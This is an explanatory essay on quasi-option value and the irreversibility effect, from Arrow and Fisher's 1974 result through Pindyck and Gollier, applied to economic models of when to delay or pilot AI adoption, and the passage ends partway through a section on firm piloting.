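# Quasi-option value and the irreversibility effect as a case for delaying AI

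## What do quasi-option value and the irreversibility effect mean?

Quasi-option value is what a decision-maker who has postponed an irreversible choice gains from being able to use new information later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that standard cost-benefit analysis, which judges a project by adding up its expected gains and losses, leaves this gain out and so makes irreversible projects look better than they are. Henry called this result the irreversibility effect, meaning that expecting to learn more later tends to make a more flexible choice optimal today. Economists developed the idea for dams, mines and forests, but it is also an argument for slowing down artificial intelligence.

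The effect arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning. If the decision-maker already knows what the project will bring, there is nothing to learn. If the project is easy to reverse, they can start now and stop if they get bad news. And if no new information will arrive before the next chance to decide, delay gains nothing, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out.

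*The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) gives an example with all of these features. Botanists had found a wild relative of corn in a remote, mountainous part of Mexico that was slated for development. Farmers must replant ordinary corn every year, but the wild grass is a perennial. A successful hybrid could save American farmers about $4 billion a year in seed and preparation, though Fisher and Krutilla call this figure highly conjectural. If the land had been developed before botanists found the grass, nobody would have known about the loss.

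Their other example, Yellowstone National Park, shows why irreversibility favors preservation. The geysers could supply geothermal power. Legislators who protect them today can repeal the protection whenever the country needs the electricity badly enough. But once power plants have drawn down the underground pressure, no law will bring back Old Faithful, so development removes the option to preserve the geysers later.

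### The result of 1974

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs will "in certain important cases" reduce the net benefits of the activity that causes them, so an efficient policy restricts the activity somewhat. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) illustrates the mechanism with a simplified version in which a planner can develop a tract of land now, develop it in the next period, or leave it alone. The planner knows the returns from development but not the future value of the untouched land. Development will have been right if that value turns out to be small and a mistake if it turns out to be large.

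Suppose development looks worthwhile on average in the second period. A planner who expects to learn nothing should develop at once if the first period shows any gain. A planner who will know the truth before the second period should develop at once only if the first-period gain exceeds the expected loss that waiting would avoid. It equals the loss from having developed land that proves more valuable undeveloped, multiplied by the probability of that case and discounted to today.

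Henry published his version in 1974, in an article on the irreversibility effect and a companion paper, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Graham-Tomasi describes the effect as a fall in the expected net benefits of development, compared with a calculation that treats the future as certain. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) counts himself among the generations of analysts who calculated that way, replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages.

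None of this requires risk aversion, the preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same average. A planner who cares only about average money returns reaches the same conclusion. Without information, she must choose one action for every case, so she picks the one with the highest average return. If she has information, she can pick the best action in each case, and her average return can't be lower. Fisher and Krutilla prove the theorem this way, using a rule about averages called Jensen's inequality.

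The "quasi" distinguishes the term from "option value", which economists already used for the premium a risk-averse person might pay to keep something available, such as a wilderness they may want to visit later. Unlike quasi-option value, that premium depends on attitudes to risk, and it can be negative.

The proof depends on Fisher and Krutilla's assumption that the planner will learn the same amount whether or not she develops. This is learning by waiting, where information about harms arrives whether or not anyone uses the land or the technology widely. They consider this plausible for wild species because people discover a plant's medicinal properties through research, not by clearing its habitat. The conclusion no longer follows under learning by deployment, where information about harms arrives only through real use. Christian Gollier and Robert Pindyck later identified other conditions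 under which the effect weakens or reverses.

### A two-period model

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, reduces the theory to two periods and a yes-or-no choice. Let x₁ be today's decision and x₂ the next period's, where 0 means preserve and 1 means develop. Development is permanent, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. θ is what the decision-maker is unsure about, and she learns its value between the two periods. Total welfare is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₁, x₂, θ), where u₂ is already discounted to the present.

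Four expected values follow. E means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. The letters A, N, P and L are shorthand for Traeger's longer notation.

- Act now: A = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]
- Never act: N = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]
- Postpone and learn nothing: P = u₁(0) + max{E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], E[u₂(0, 1, θ)]}
- Postpone and learn: L = u₁(0) + E[max{u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ)}]

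P and L differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. In P the decision-maker averages over θ and then chooses, while in L she chooses after seeing θ, and the average is taken over those better choices. Acting now has the same value in both, because it leaves no later decision that new information could change.

The three quantities in the decision rule are differences between these values:

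- Net present value, NPV = A − N: expected benefits minus expected costs of acting now rather than never, in today's value.
- Simple option value, SOV = P − N: the value of still being able to act later even if nothing new comes to light.
- Quasi-option value, QOV = L − P: the gain from being able to use new information later, given postponement.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves a project when NPV is positive. That test compares now with never and ignores later. The right comparison is between A and L, the value of waiting with one's eyes open. Subtract N from both and the left side becomes NPV, while the right side, L − N, is the sum of QOV and SOV. So acting now is best only if

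NPV > QOV + SOV.

In Traeger's example, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, with equal chances. Doing nothing pays 0, and waiting one period reveals the project's true payoff. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period.

Acting now costs 1 and pays 2 on average, so A = −1 + 2 = 1. Never acting gives N = 0, so NPV = 1 and the project is good by the ordinary test.

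If the decision-maker waits but learns nothing, she faces the same gamble one period later, worth 1 then and β today. That is better than giving up on the project, so P = β and SOV = β. Since β is below 1, waiting without learning is worth less than going ahead now.

If she learns, she goes ahead in the good case and earns 4 − 1 = 3, worth 3β today. In the bad case she stays out and earns 0. The average is L = 3β/2, so QOV = 3β/2 − β = β/2. This equals the expected loss she avoids, because without the information she would have a one-half chance of spending 1 on a worthless project in the next period.

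She should wait if QOV + SOV exceeds NPV. In this example, that means 3β/2 > 1, or β > 2/3. If β is 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35, compared with 1 for acting now. If β is 0.5, waiting is worth only 0.75, so she should act now.

At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, β stays above 2/3 for a little over eight years, so this decision-maker should be willing to wait that long for her answer. But the example favors waiting, because the answer is certain to arrive and settles the matter completely, and the only downside of delay is that everything happens later.

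### Why a positive value does not settle the matter

Quasi-option value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore new information. It can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. In Traeger's example with β = 0.5, quasi-option value is 0.25, but acting immediately is still correct.

If the good payoff is changed from 4 to 2, QOV stays at β/2, but NPV and SOV both drop to zero, so waiting is now better at any positive β. The two projects have identical quasi-option values but call for different decisions. Showing that waiting has option value is therefore not enough to show that we should wait, which also requires a comparison with NPV.

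The economist A. Myrick Freeman made this mistake in 1984, when he argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, L − A in the notation above, which can be negative. They also cited Arrow and Fisher's caveat in the original article that irreversibility alone is no reason to reject an action; it lowers the benefits, which one then weighs against the costs "in the usual way".

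Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax, a notional charge on acting now that corrects the decision of someone who ignores the possibility of learning later. In Traeger's example, such a person compares A = 1 with P = β and always acts now. If she is charged β/2 for acting now, she compares 1 − β/2 with β and correctly waits when β exceeds 2/3.

However, Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman that nobody can estimate the size of the tax separately and then add it to the sum. The size comes out of the full analysis, which must specify what the decision-maker might learn, when, and what she would do differently as a result. If no possible finding would change the later decision, QOV is zero.

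Few studies have measured the correction, so it is hard to say how much it matters in practice. The OECD chapter reports a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this effect was considerably smaller than the effect of more conventional questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues (2008) estimated a large effect from a small survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation people wanted for giving up a year's learning was more than 75 percent of their average willingness to pay for the improvements.

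Quasi-option value (QOV) also differs from the ordinary value of information, a difference Hanemann (1989) analysed in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*. Fisher and Krutilla explain that QOV assumes the decision-maker has already held off, while the ordinary value of information lets her make her best choice today, whatever that is. If her best choice is to act at once, the prospect of information next year is worth nothing to her, but QOV is still positive.

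### Real option value

Finance has a neighbouring concept with a confusingly similar name. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) compares a chance to invest with a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up the option. The real option value, as economists now call it, is the best the firm can do when it may invest now or later with better information, minus the best it can do when it must invest now or never. In the notation above:

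real option value = max{A, L} − max{A, N}.

This is the net gain from postponing, whereas quasi-option value is the gain from learning alone. Only the sign of the net gain is needed for a decision. If it is positive, one should wait; if it is zero, the ordinary NPV test applies. Traeger's example and its two variants show how the two measures differ as the good payoff rises.

| Good payoff | NPV | SOV | QOV | Real option value | Best choice today |
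|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1/4 | 0 | β/4 | β/4 | Wait |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | β/2 | β/2 | Wait |
| 4 | 1 | β | β/2 | 3β/2 − 1, or 0 if that is negative | Wait only if β > 2/3 |

Fisher claimed that the two values were equivalent, first in a 1997 working paper and then in the 2000 journal article based on it. He reasoned that the option to postpone has value only because the investor learns by waiting, and that the information has value only because she can still postpone. He also had a practical motive, since equivalence would have let environmental economists use the much larger body of results in finance.

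Mensink and Requate found flaws in the proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, which they released as a working paper in 2003 and published as a journal note in 2005. They split the real option value into the value of new information, which is identical to quasi-option value, and the value of postponement itself, which would exist even without uncertainty. Traeger writes the value of postponement as SOV − NPV. With a good payoff of 4 and β at 0.9, the value of information is 0.45 and the value of postponement is −0.10, so the real option value is 0.35, whereas Fisher's formula would give 0.45.

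Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, find that Fisher overlooked the case in which a person who expected to learn nothing would invest immediately, so she would lose something by waiting. They also find that Mensink and Requate left out the case in which she would have waited anyway. In that case the two values can be equal, as they are in the table when the good payoff is 1.5. Traeger thinks the real option value is the simpler guide to the decision, while QOV and SOV together show more about the trade-off behind it.

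### From land to AI models

The algebra doesn't refer to land, so it can also describe decisions about AI. An AI model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. A company that keeps the weights private can still publish them next year, but once it publishes them, anyone can download and run a copy, and the company can't recall those copies if the model later proves dangerous. This is the same asymmetry as the one between the geysers and the power plant, and it is why the 1974 result is relevant to AI. A pause, meaning a temporary halt to training or releasing more capable models, not a permanent ban, corresponds to x₁ = 0 in the algebra. Its quasi-option value depends on what people would learn before they had to decide again, and on whether they would then act on it.

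## When does the argument for waiting fail?

The 1974 result covers a yes-or-no decision in which restraint is easy to undo. Many decisions don't meet those conditions. With a pollutant, society usually decides how much to emit, and it can't recover the money it spends on equipment to reduce emissions. Environmental economists found that in either situation, the prospect of learning more can be a reason to do less about a danger today.

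### Choosing how much to do

Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a test for choices about how much to do. It compares two people who face the same uncertainty but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. Which of them should do more today depends on how the value of one more unit, assuming the best possible response later, changes with beliefs about the danger. Good information pushes beliefs towards the extremes, so someone who starts at 50 percent ends up nearer to 0 or 100. If the extra unit is worth less on average at the extremes than in the middle (its value is a concave function of beliefs), the person who expects to learn more should do less today. If it is worth more on average at the extremes (a convex function), she should do more. If the function is neither concave nor convex, expecting to learn more can favour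 doing either more or less.

Climate change is a difficult case for the argument. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, showed that a society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today to avoid irreversible damage, or to spend less on pollution control to avoid wasting the money. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. In the working-paper version, they also adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, expecting better information was a reason to cut emissions less today.

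The difficulty is that today's emissions do two things. They limit what society can do later, as development does in Arrow and Fisher's account, but they also add directly to later harm. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out what the answer depends on when both happen at once. In their model, a society consumes a free good that may turn out to be toxic. It consumes c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. A fraction δ of the first amount is still around in the second period, and each accumulated unit does harm x, which nobody knows at the start. Between the periods, scientists run experiments that reveal something about x. The society wants to maximise

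u(c₁) + E[v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))],

where u and v measure its satisfaction in the two periods, E is the average over what it might learn and what the harm might be, and it chooses c₂ after seeing the results. Gollier and his co-authors asked whether better experiments would reduce the best choice of c₁. If so, economics would support one reading of the precautionary principle, the rule in the Rio Declaration that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection.

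Better experiments have two opposed effects on c₁. The wealth effect raises c₁ because a society that will know more can use the good freely if it proves safe and cut back if it proves dangerous. It therefore expects to be better off later and has less reason to make sacrifices now. The precautionary effect lowers c₁ because later consumption will depend on the experimental results and is therefore less predictable today. A cautious society consumes less of the good now to guard against that uncertainty.

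Absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, determines the strength of the wealth effect. It measures how quickly the benefit of an extra unit falls as consumption rises. Absolute prudence, −v‴/v″, determines the strength of the precautionary effect. It measures how strongly a person wants to save more when her future income becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues show that better information lowers consumption today only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion.

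The condition that prudence be at least twice risk aversion is easiest to interpret under constant relative risk aversion, a standard assumption in which v′(c) = c^(−γ) and a single coefficient γ describes attitudes to risk. Risk aversion is then γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds when γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, or γ ≤ 1. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction and the two effects cancel out. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the wealth effect is larger, and better science is a reason to consume more of the suspect good now.

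The answer depends on γ, whose value economists haven't settled. Gollier and his co-authors report estimates from 0.1 to 100, and note that explaining the historical gap between returns on shares and bonds would require a value of about 30. They also found no general answer for utility functions outside a family that includes this one, because one can always construct a case in which better information reduces consumption today and another in which it increases it. Restricting the problem to small risks, or to risks with only two possible levels of harm, restores the prudence condition.

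Gollier and colleagues then added irreversibility in the 1974 sense by requiring c₂ to be at least zero, so that society can't remove the accumulated stock faster than it decays naturally. They simulated the model for three values of the coefficient and varied the quality of the news, from useless to good enough to move the probability of the worse outcome from 50 percent to either 30 or 70 percent.

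With a coefficient of 0.5, moving from useless news to the best news reduced consumption today from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With a coefficient of 1, learning had no effect without the constraint, but sufficiently good news reduced consumption with it, which is the irreversibility effect on its own. Many climate models assume a coefficient of 1 and leave out the constraint, which may be why learning hardly matters in their results.

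With a coefficient of 2, better news increased consumption when there was no constraint. Adding the constraint meant that irreversibility favored caution, but in this simulation it didn't always outweigh the first effect. A small improvement in the news slightly lowered constrained consumption at one point in the range and raised it at another.

In *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (2003), Gollier and Treich identify conditions under which the precautionary principle is an efficient guide, and explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when pollution is global. In *Option Value and Precaution* (2012), they conclude that the link from uncertainty to flexibility fits the irreversibility effect but has a "weak economic basis" because of the other effects that come with it.

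### How common are the exceptions?

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher think this literature makes the 1974 result look more fragile than it is. Learning always favors the flexible choice when a problem passes Epstein's test, but it may also do so when the problem fails. Since Gollier and his co-authors build on that test, Narain and her co-authors argue that the prudence condition is sufficient but not necessary for the irreversibility effect.

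They are right about any particular case, but the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Gollier et al. asked when every improvement in information leads to more caution, which requires a stronger condition than caution in a single problem does. Their simulation with a coefficient of 2 also shows the effect failing with the irreversibility constraint in place.

Narain and colleagues accept two genuine violations of the irreversibility effect but consider both special cases. One is a numerical example that Freixas and Laffont published in 1984, in which the benefits follow a cosine wave. Changing one stretch of the curve restored the effect, and ordinary economic models don't have curves like that.

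The argument can also fail in a savings problem from Epstein's article. A person divides her wealth over three periods, and before the second she learns something about the return on her later savings. Saving more in the first period keeps her options open, so the irreversibility effect predicts that she will save more if she expects to learn more. The usual formula for her preferences has one parameter, γ, for both her dislike of risk and her dislike of uneven consumption over time. When γ is above 1, she saves less, but we can't tell from the formula which dislike is responsible. Narain and her co-authors ran simulations that separate the two, and found that learning sometimes reduced her savings if she was unwilling to shift consumption between periods, but never if she was willing, however risk-averse she was.

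They call this case special because the benefits of an investment are normally just discounted and added up, with no preference for spreading them evenly. That is a fair description of most cost-benefit analysis, but it is less convincing for a society deciding how much to consume over several decades. Under the usual formula, any γ above 1 implies this unwillingness, and much of the range of estimates is above 1. The exception remains in the published version, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2007). In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) later derived the exact condition and showed that the effect of future information on today's choice is generally ambiguous, except in a set of models they list.

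Nobody in this debate disputes the original result for all-or-nothing choices, and Epstein proved that it holds for any improvement in information, however partial. Publishing an AI model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice. How much computing power to use for training and how widely to deploy a model are questions of amount, and for these it takes a formal model of the particular case to show whether expecting to learn more is a reason to do less now.

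The flexible choice also isn't always obvious. Epstein described a firm that must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. He found that expecting to learn the price could make the firm buy either more machines or fewer. Narain and colleagues reply that either can be the flexible choice, since a small stock of machines leaves the firm the widest range of possible output if workers can easily replace machines, and a large stock does if they can't.

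### When protection is irreversible too

In the Yellowstone example, protection was the flexible choice because legislators could repeal it at any time. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that protective policies are often hard to undo as well. If a government makes power stations install scrubbers and later learns that the pollution was harmless, it can repeal the rule, but society can't recover the money already spent. This sunk cost is a reason to wait before adopting the policy, and opponents of AI laws have since used this argument. Averting irreversible harm is a sunk benefit, which is a reason to adopt the policy early. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both, so it can favor acting too early or too late.

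Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, illustrates this with a policy that costs $2 billion and permanently stops emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each accumulated ton does $20 of harm a year, and 2 percent of the stock disappears annually. In ten years, society will learn whether each ton will do $10 or $30 of harm a year from then on, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The discount rate is 4 percent. Waiting here means letting the pollution continue, the reverse of what it meant for the planner with a tract of land.

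If emissions went on forever, they would do harm with a present value of $2.5 billion, so the policy has a net present value of $0.5 billion and passes the ordinary test. But the government could wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the harm turns out to be high.

Adopting the policy now costs $2 billion for certain. Waiting leaves a one-half chance of spending that amount in ten years, which has an expected present cost of $0.670 billion, so adopting now costs $1.330 billion more. Avoiding ten years of emissions is worth $0.824 billion. Adopting now also avoids the emissions that would continue after year ten if the harm proved low and the government never adopted the policy, which is worth another $0.419 billion. The total benefit is $1.243 billion, which is $0.087 billion less than the extra cost, so it is better to wait.

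If only 1 percent of the pollutant disappears each year, the cost of adopting the policy now stays the same but the benefit rises to $1.492 billion, so the government should adopt it immediately. Pindyck attributes the change to greater irreversibility, but part of it arises because a longer-lived pollutant does more total harm, which doubles the policy's net present value to $1 billion.

The answer also changes if the policy is easier to undo. Suppose the government could recover 90 percent of the $2 billion by abandoning the policy in year ten. It would do so if the harm proved low, because the $1.8 billion refund would exceed the $1.25 billion of harm from renewed emissions. The possible refund cuts the cost of adopting now to $0.726 billion. The benefit also falls, to $0.824 billion, because emissions would now resume in the low-harm case whether or not the government had acted early.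 The cost falls by more than the benefit, so adopting now beats waiting by $0.098 billion. The two options break even at a refund of about 75 percent.

| Case | Cost of adopting now | Benefit of adopting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| Pollutant decays half as fast | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Adopt now |
| 90 percent of the policy cost is recoverable | $0.726 billion | $0.824 billion | Adopt now |
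| Future harm is $0 or $40 a ton, not $10 or $30 | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |

Being able to start small does not always remove the reason to wait. Pindyck also let the government choose the size of the cut, with each further ton costing more to eliminate than the last. If the first ton cost $4,000, the best immediate cut was about 108,000 tons, but waiting was still better by $68 million. If the first ton cost $1,000, cutting at once was better. However, his model allows only one cut. A government that could make a small cut now and a larger one later would have more reason to start.

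### Good news and bad news

The last row of the table shows what Pindyck calls the "good news principle". Future harm is now more uncertain, but its average is still $20 a ton. The advantage of waiting rises from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion, even though harm could now reach $40 a ton. If the harm turns out to be high, a government that waited adopts the policy in year ten and has lost only ten years. If it turns out to be zero, a government that acted early has wasted $2 billion. With the average held fixed, only the size of that potential waste affects the timing.

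Bad outcomes still matter. The principle isolates the effect of greater uncertainty, but evidence that the worst case is worse than people thought also raises the average harm if nothing offsets it, and that favors acting sooner. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, warns against confusing greater uncertainty with greater average harm, and also describes a "bad news principle" that works in the opposite direction. If a pollutant stays around for a long time and the rules against it are easy to relax, society can relax them after good news but can't undo past emissions after bad news, so greater uncertainty calls for stricter rules now.

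Which principle dominates depends on whether the damage or the policy is harder to reverse. Most of the climate studies in Pindyck's review that leave out catastrophes favor waiting to adopt a policy. Kolstad found in one simulation that only the sunk cost of pollution control mattered, because temperatures rise slowly enough for society to cut emissions a little more later. Fisher, who co-wrote the 1974 article, reached a similar conclusion with Narain in 2003. In Pindyck's own continuous-time model, the pollutant never decays, yet in his main case the policy's expected benefits had to be more than twice its cost before it was worth adopting. His explanation is that adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost at once, while another year of inaction adds only one more year of emissions.

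That reasoning fails if another year of emissions could cause a catastrophe. Pindyck describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which a catastrophe permanently reduces welfare to zero. If its probability doesn't depend on the amount of pollution, people should pollute more now, since restraint won't reduce the risk. If the probability rises steeply with accumulated pollution, they should pollute less, and if it rises slowly, either more or less pollution could be best. Tsur and Zemel studied a catastrophe that happens once a pollutant accumulates to some unknown level, and found that the best policy is strongly cautious and keeps the accumulated amount within fixed limits. But Pindyck notes that the catastrophe in such studies is more or less assumed rather than inferred from evidence.

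## What do economic models of AI adoption conclude about delay?

In Pindyck's pollution example, the government learns the true harm in year ten whether or not it has acted. Economists who model AI disagree about whether its harms will likewise become known with time or only through widespread use, and this disagreement explains most of the difference in their advice.

The results of these models are all theoretical, derived from equations and illustrative parameters. None of the papers measures how quickly AI's harms become visible, or how much sooner wider use would reveal them.

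### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may cause a disaster, which would harm every sector using it and could leave any of them unable to switch back. As an example of lock-in, they suggest that language models in secondary schools may be impossible to remove even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

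Let μ be the probability society assigns to a disaster being on the way, and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if there is one. Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that none is coming, so μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). If μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.05, μ falls to about 8 percent after twenty years without a disaster and 3 percent after forty.

A sector should switch once today's gain exceeds the disaster's expected arrival rate, times the chance of lock-in, times the loss from lock-in:

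αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (d − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates gₙ and gₒ. A sector produces Qₒ with the old technology and αQₙ with the new one. The chance of lock-in is η, the harm after a disaster is dQₙ a year, and ρ is the discount rate. The bracket is what a locked-in sector loses, which is the old technology's output plus the harm, minus the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − g converts a stream that grows at rate g into its present value.

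As long as no disaster occurs, μ keeps falling and the new technology's advantage keeps growing, so every sector eventually meets the condition. The best policy is therefore a finite delay in each sector, with a permanent ban only if the disaster comes first. The sectors where the technology could do the least harm switch first, and adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

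In the paper's quantitative example, the two technologies start out equally good. The old one improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. The discount rate is 4 percent, half of the sectors using the new technology are stuck with it after a disaster, and harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. The example starts with a 20 percent probability of disaster, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser harms.

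Full adoption then takes about 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster one. Adoption of the faster technology starts earlier, since the condition above implies that its first sector switches after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, but the most harmful sectors switch to it later. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and that a few years' delay loses little when future output grows almost as fast as people discount it.

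This result depends heavily on the discount rate. At a discount rate of 4 percent, growth of 3.8 percent is only 0.2 points below the discount rate, so the loss from lock-in in the most harmful sector equals 2,050 years of its initial output, compared with 336 years when growth is 2.6 percent. At a discount rate of 6 percent, the same condition gives full adoption in about year 24 for the faster technology and year 31 for the slower one, so faster growth brings full adoption forward. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in any sector where the harm is smaller than the new technology's output.

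The case for delay depends on the assumption that using the technology in more sectors doesn't make a disaster more likely or help society learn sooner whether one will happen. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they also list learning from early adoption as a question for future work. The model also assumes that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so it can't be used to estimate what is lost by delaying development rather than use.

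In this model, firms would adopt AI too soon because they count only part of the harm they do to others. A tax could slow them down, but a single tax rate can't make sectors adopt it in the right order if the most harmful sectors are also the most profitable.

### Learning by deployment

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) treats adoption itself as the source of information about harm. The model has two periods, and in each one a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, from 0 to 1. Full adoption brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, a larger harm d. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out before the second period equals the share adopted in the first, x₁. The planner therefore learns nothing if no AI is adopted in the first period, and learns for certain whether AI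 is harmful if it is fully adopted.

Suppose first that adoption is reversible. A planner who adopts fully gets b − μd on average in the first period. She then continues only if AI has proved harmless, so the expected benefit of continuing is worth β(1 − μ)b today, where β is the discount factor. She should adopt if the sum of these two terms is positive, which is possible even when b − μd is negative. It may therefore be worth accepting an expected loss now to find out whether AI is safe. Reversibility strengthens this case because she can stop if AI proves harmful.

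If adoption is irreversible, the planner can't reduce it in the second period below its first-period level, x₁. More adoption now makes a warning more likely, but it also leaves less further adoption to prevent when the warning comes. The expected saving from learning is βμ(d − b)x₁(1 − x₁), which is zero when none or all of the economy has adopted and largest when half has.

The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period when the benefit is 1, the harm is 3 and β is 0.9. These values are illustrative and not from the paper. The last column assumes learning by waiting, which Gans calls "lab learning", with a 50 percent chance that the lab detects a real harm.

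| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by deployment, reversible | Learning by deployment, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 30% | Full | Full | 59% | None |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% | None |
| 40% | None | Full | None | None |
| 50% | None | None | None | None |

At 30 percent, the planner would adopt fully if she expected to learn nothing. If adoption is irreversible, she adopts less when she expects to learn, and less still when she can learn by waiting. This is the irreversibility effect again. At 35 percent, she would not adopt at all without learning, but a large trial is justified if she can learn by deploying, even though she can't undo it.

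Gans still finds delay optimal in several cases. An optimistic planner should delay at least part of adoption if it is irreversible and the risk isn't too small, however she learns. A pessimistic planner should wait if a good enough lab result is coming, even if adoption is reversible. And if harm is likely enough, no experiment is worth running.

His model suits harms that society can survive and then stop. He has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and sets catastrophic risk aside as a worry about a different kind of AI. If the harm in the example were 100 times the benefit, a full reversible trial would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 1.9 percent. That is almost twice the limit without learning, but it leaves little room for experiments with a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

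The more realistic source of learning depends on the harm. Gans notes that laboratory testing works for drugs and building materials because they behave much the same way after release. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology, as students may do with generative AI. A social media algorithm can look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. But experts can search for some dangerous abilities before release, which is called red-teaming. Both models could therefore be right about different harms, and a single AI system can pose both kinds.

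### Partial deployment

The choice between waiting and full adoption looks less stark if a small trial can reveal most of what a large one would. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), an opinion piece, recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while the damage can still be limited. Gans's formal model supports small trials less than this suggests, because in it the chance of detecting harm rises only in proportion to adoption, so a trial covering 1 percent of the economy would have a 1 percent chance of exposing a harm.

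Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first users provide the most information. In their model, a test on n people produces information with probability (n/κ)ᵃ, where a is less than 1 and κ is the number of users that makes information certain. If a is one half, a test on 1 percent of κ has a 10 percent chance of being informative, and a test on a quarter of κ has a 50 percent chance. If the developer can withdraw the product, some testing is therefore always worthwhile, because testing on the first few users risks little harm and reveals a lot.

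Under the best policy in their model, the regulator allows full release if it is confident that expected benefits exceed expected harms. Otherwise it requires a test on a limited number of users, then approves or withdraws the product. This is a form of regulatory sandbox, a limited trial before general release. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a different kind, in which low-harm sectors adopt freely while high-harm sectors wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this sandbox is better than leaving firms alone.

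Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a limit on users over a tax because developers tend to be more optimistic than society. A developer who thinks harm is unlikely expects to pay little under a tax on actual harm, so the tax doesn't deter her enough. The regulator could correct for this only if it knew what each developer believed. As an example of limited release, they cite Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely.

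All of this assumes that the regulator can reverse a release. For irreversible releases, Guerreiro and colleagues set β to zero, which gives the future no weight. They conclude that the regulator should allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest, which is the ordinary cost-benefit test. But setting β to zero makes information worthless by assumption, so their model can't show whether postponing an irreversible release would be better.

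### When firms pilot early and commit late

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. Installing means paying a sunk cost for a system that may benefit only partly from later improvements in AI. Waiting lets the firm see how good AI becomes before it pays. With a pilot, the firm can still delay full installation while it learns how to use AI well.

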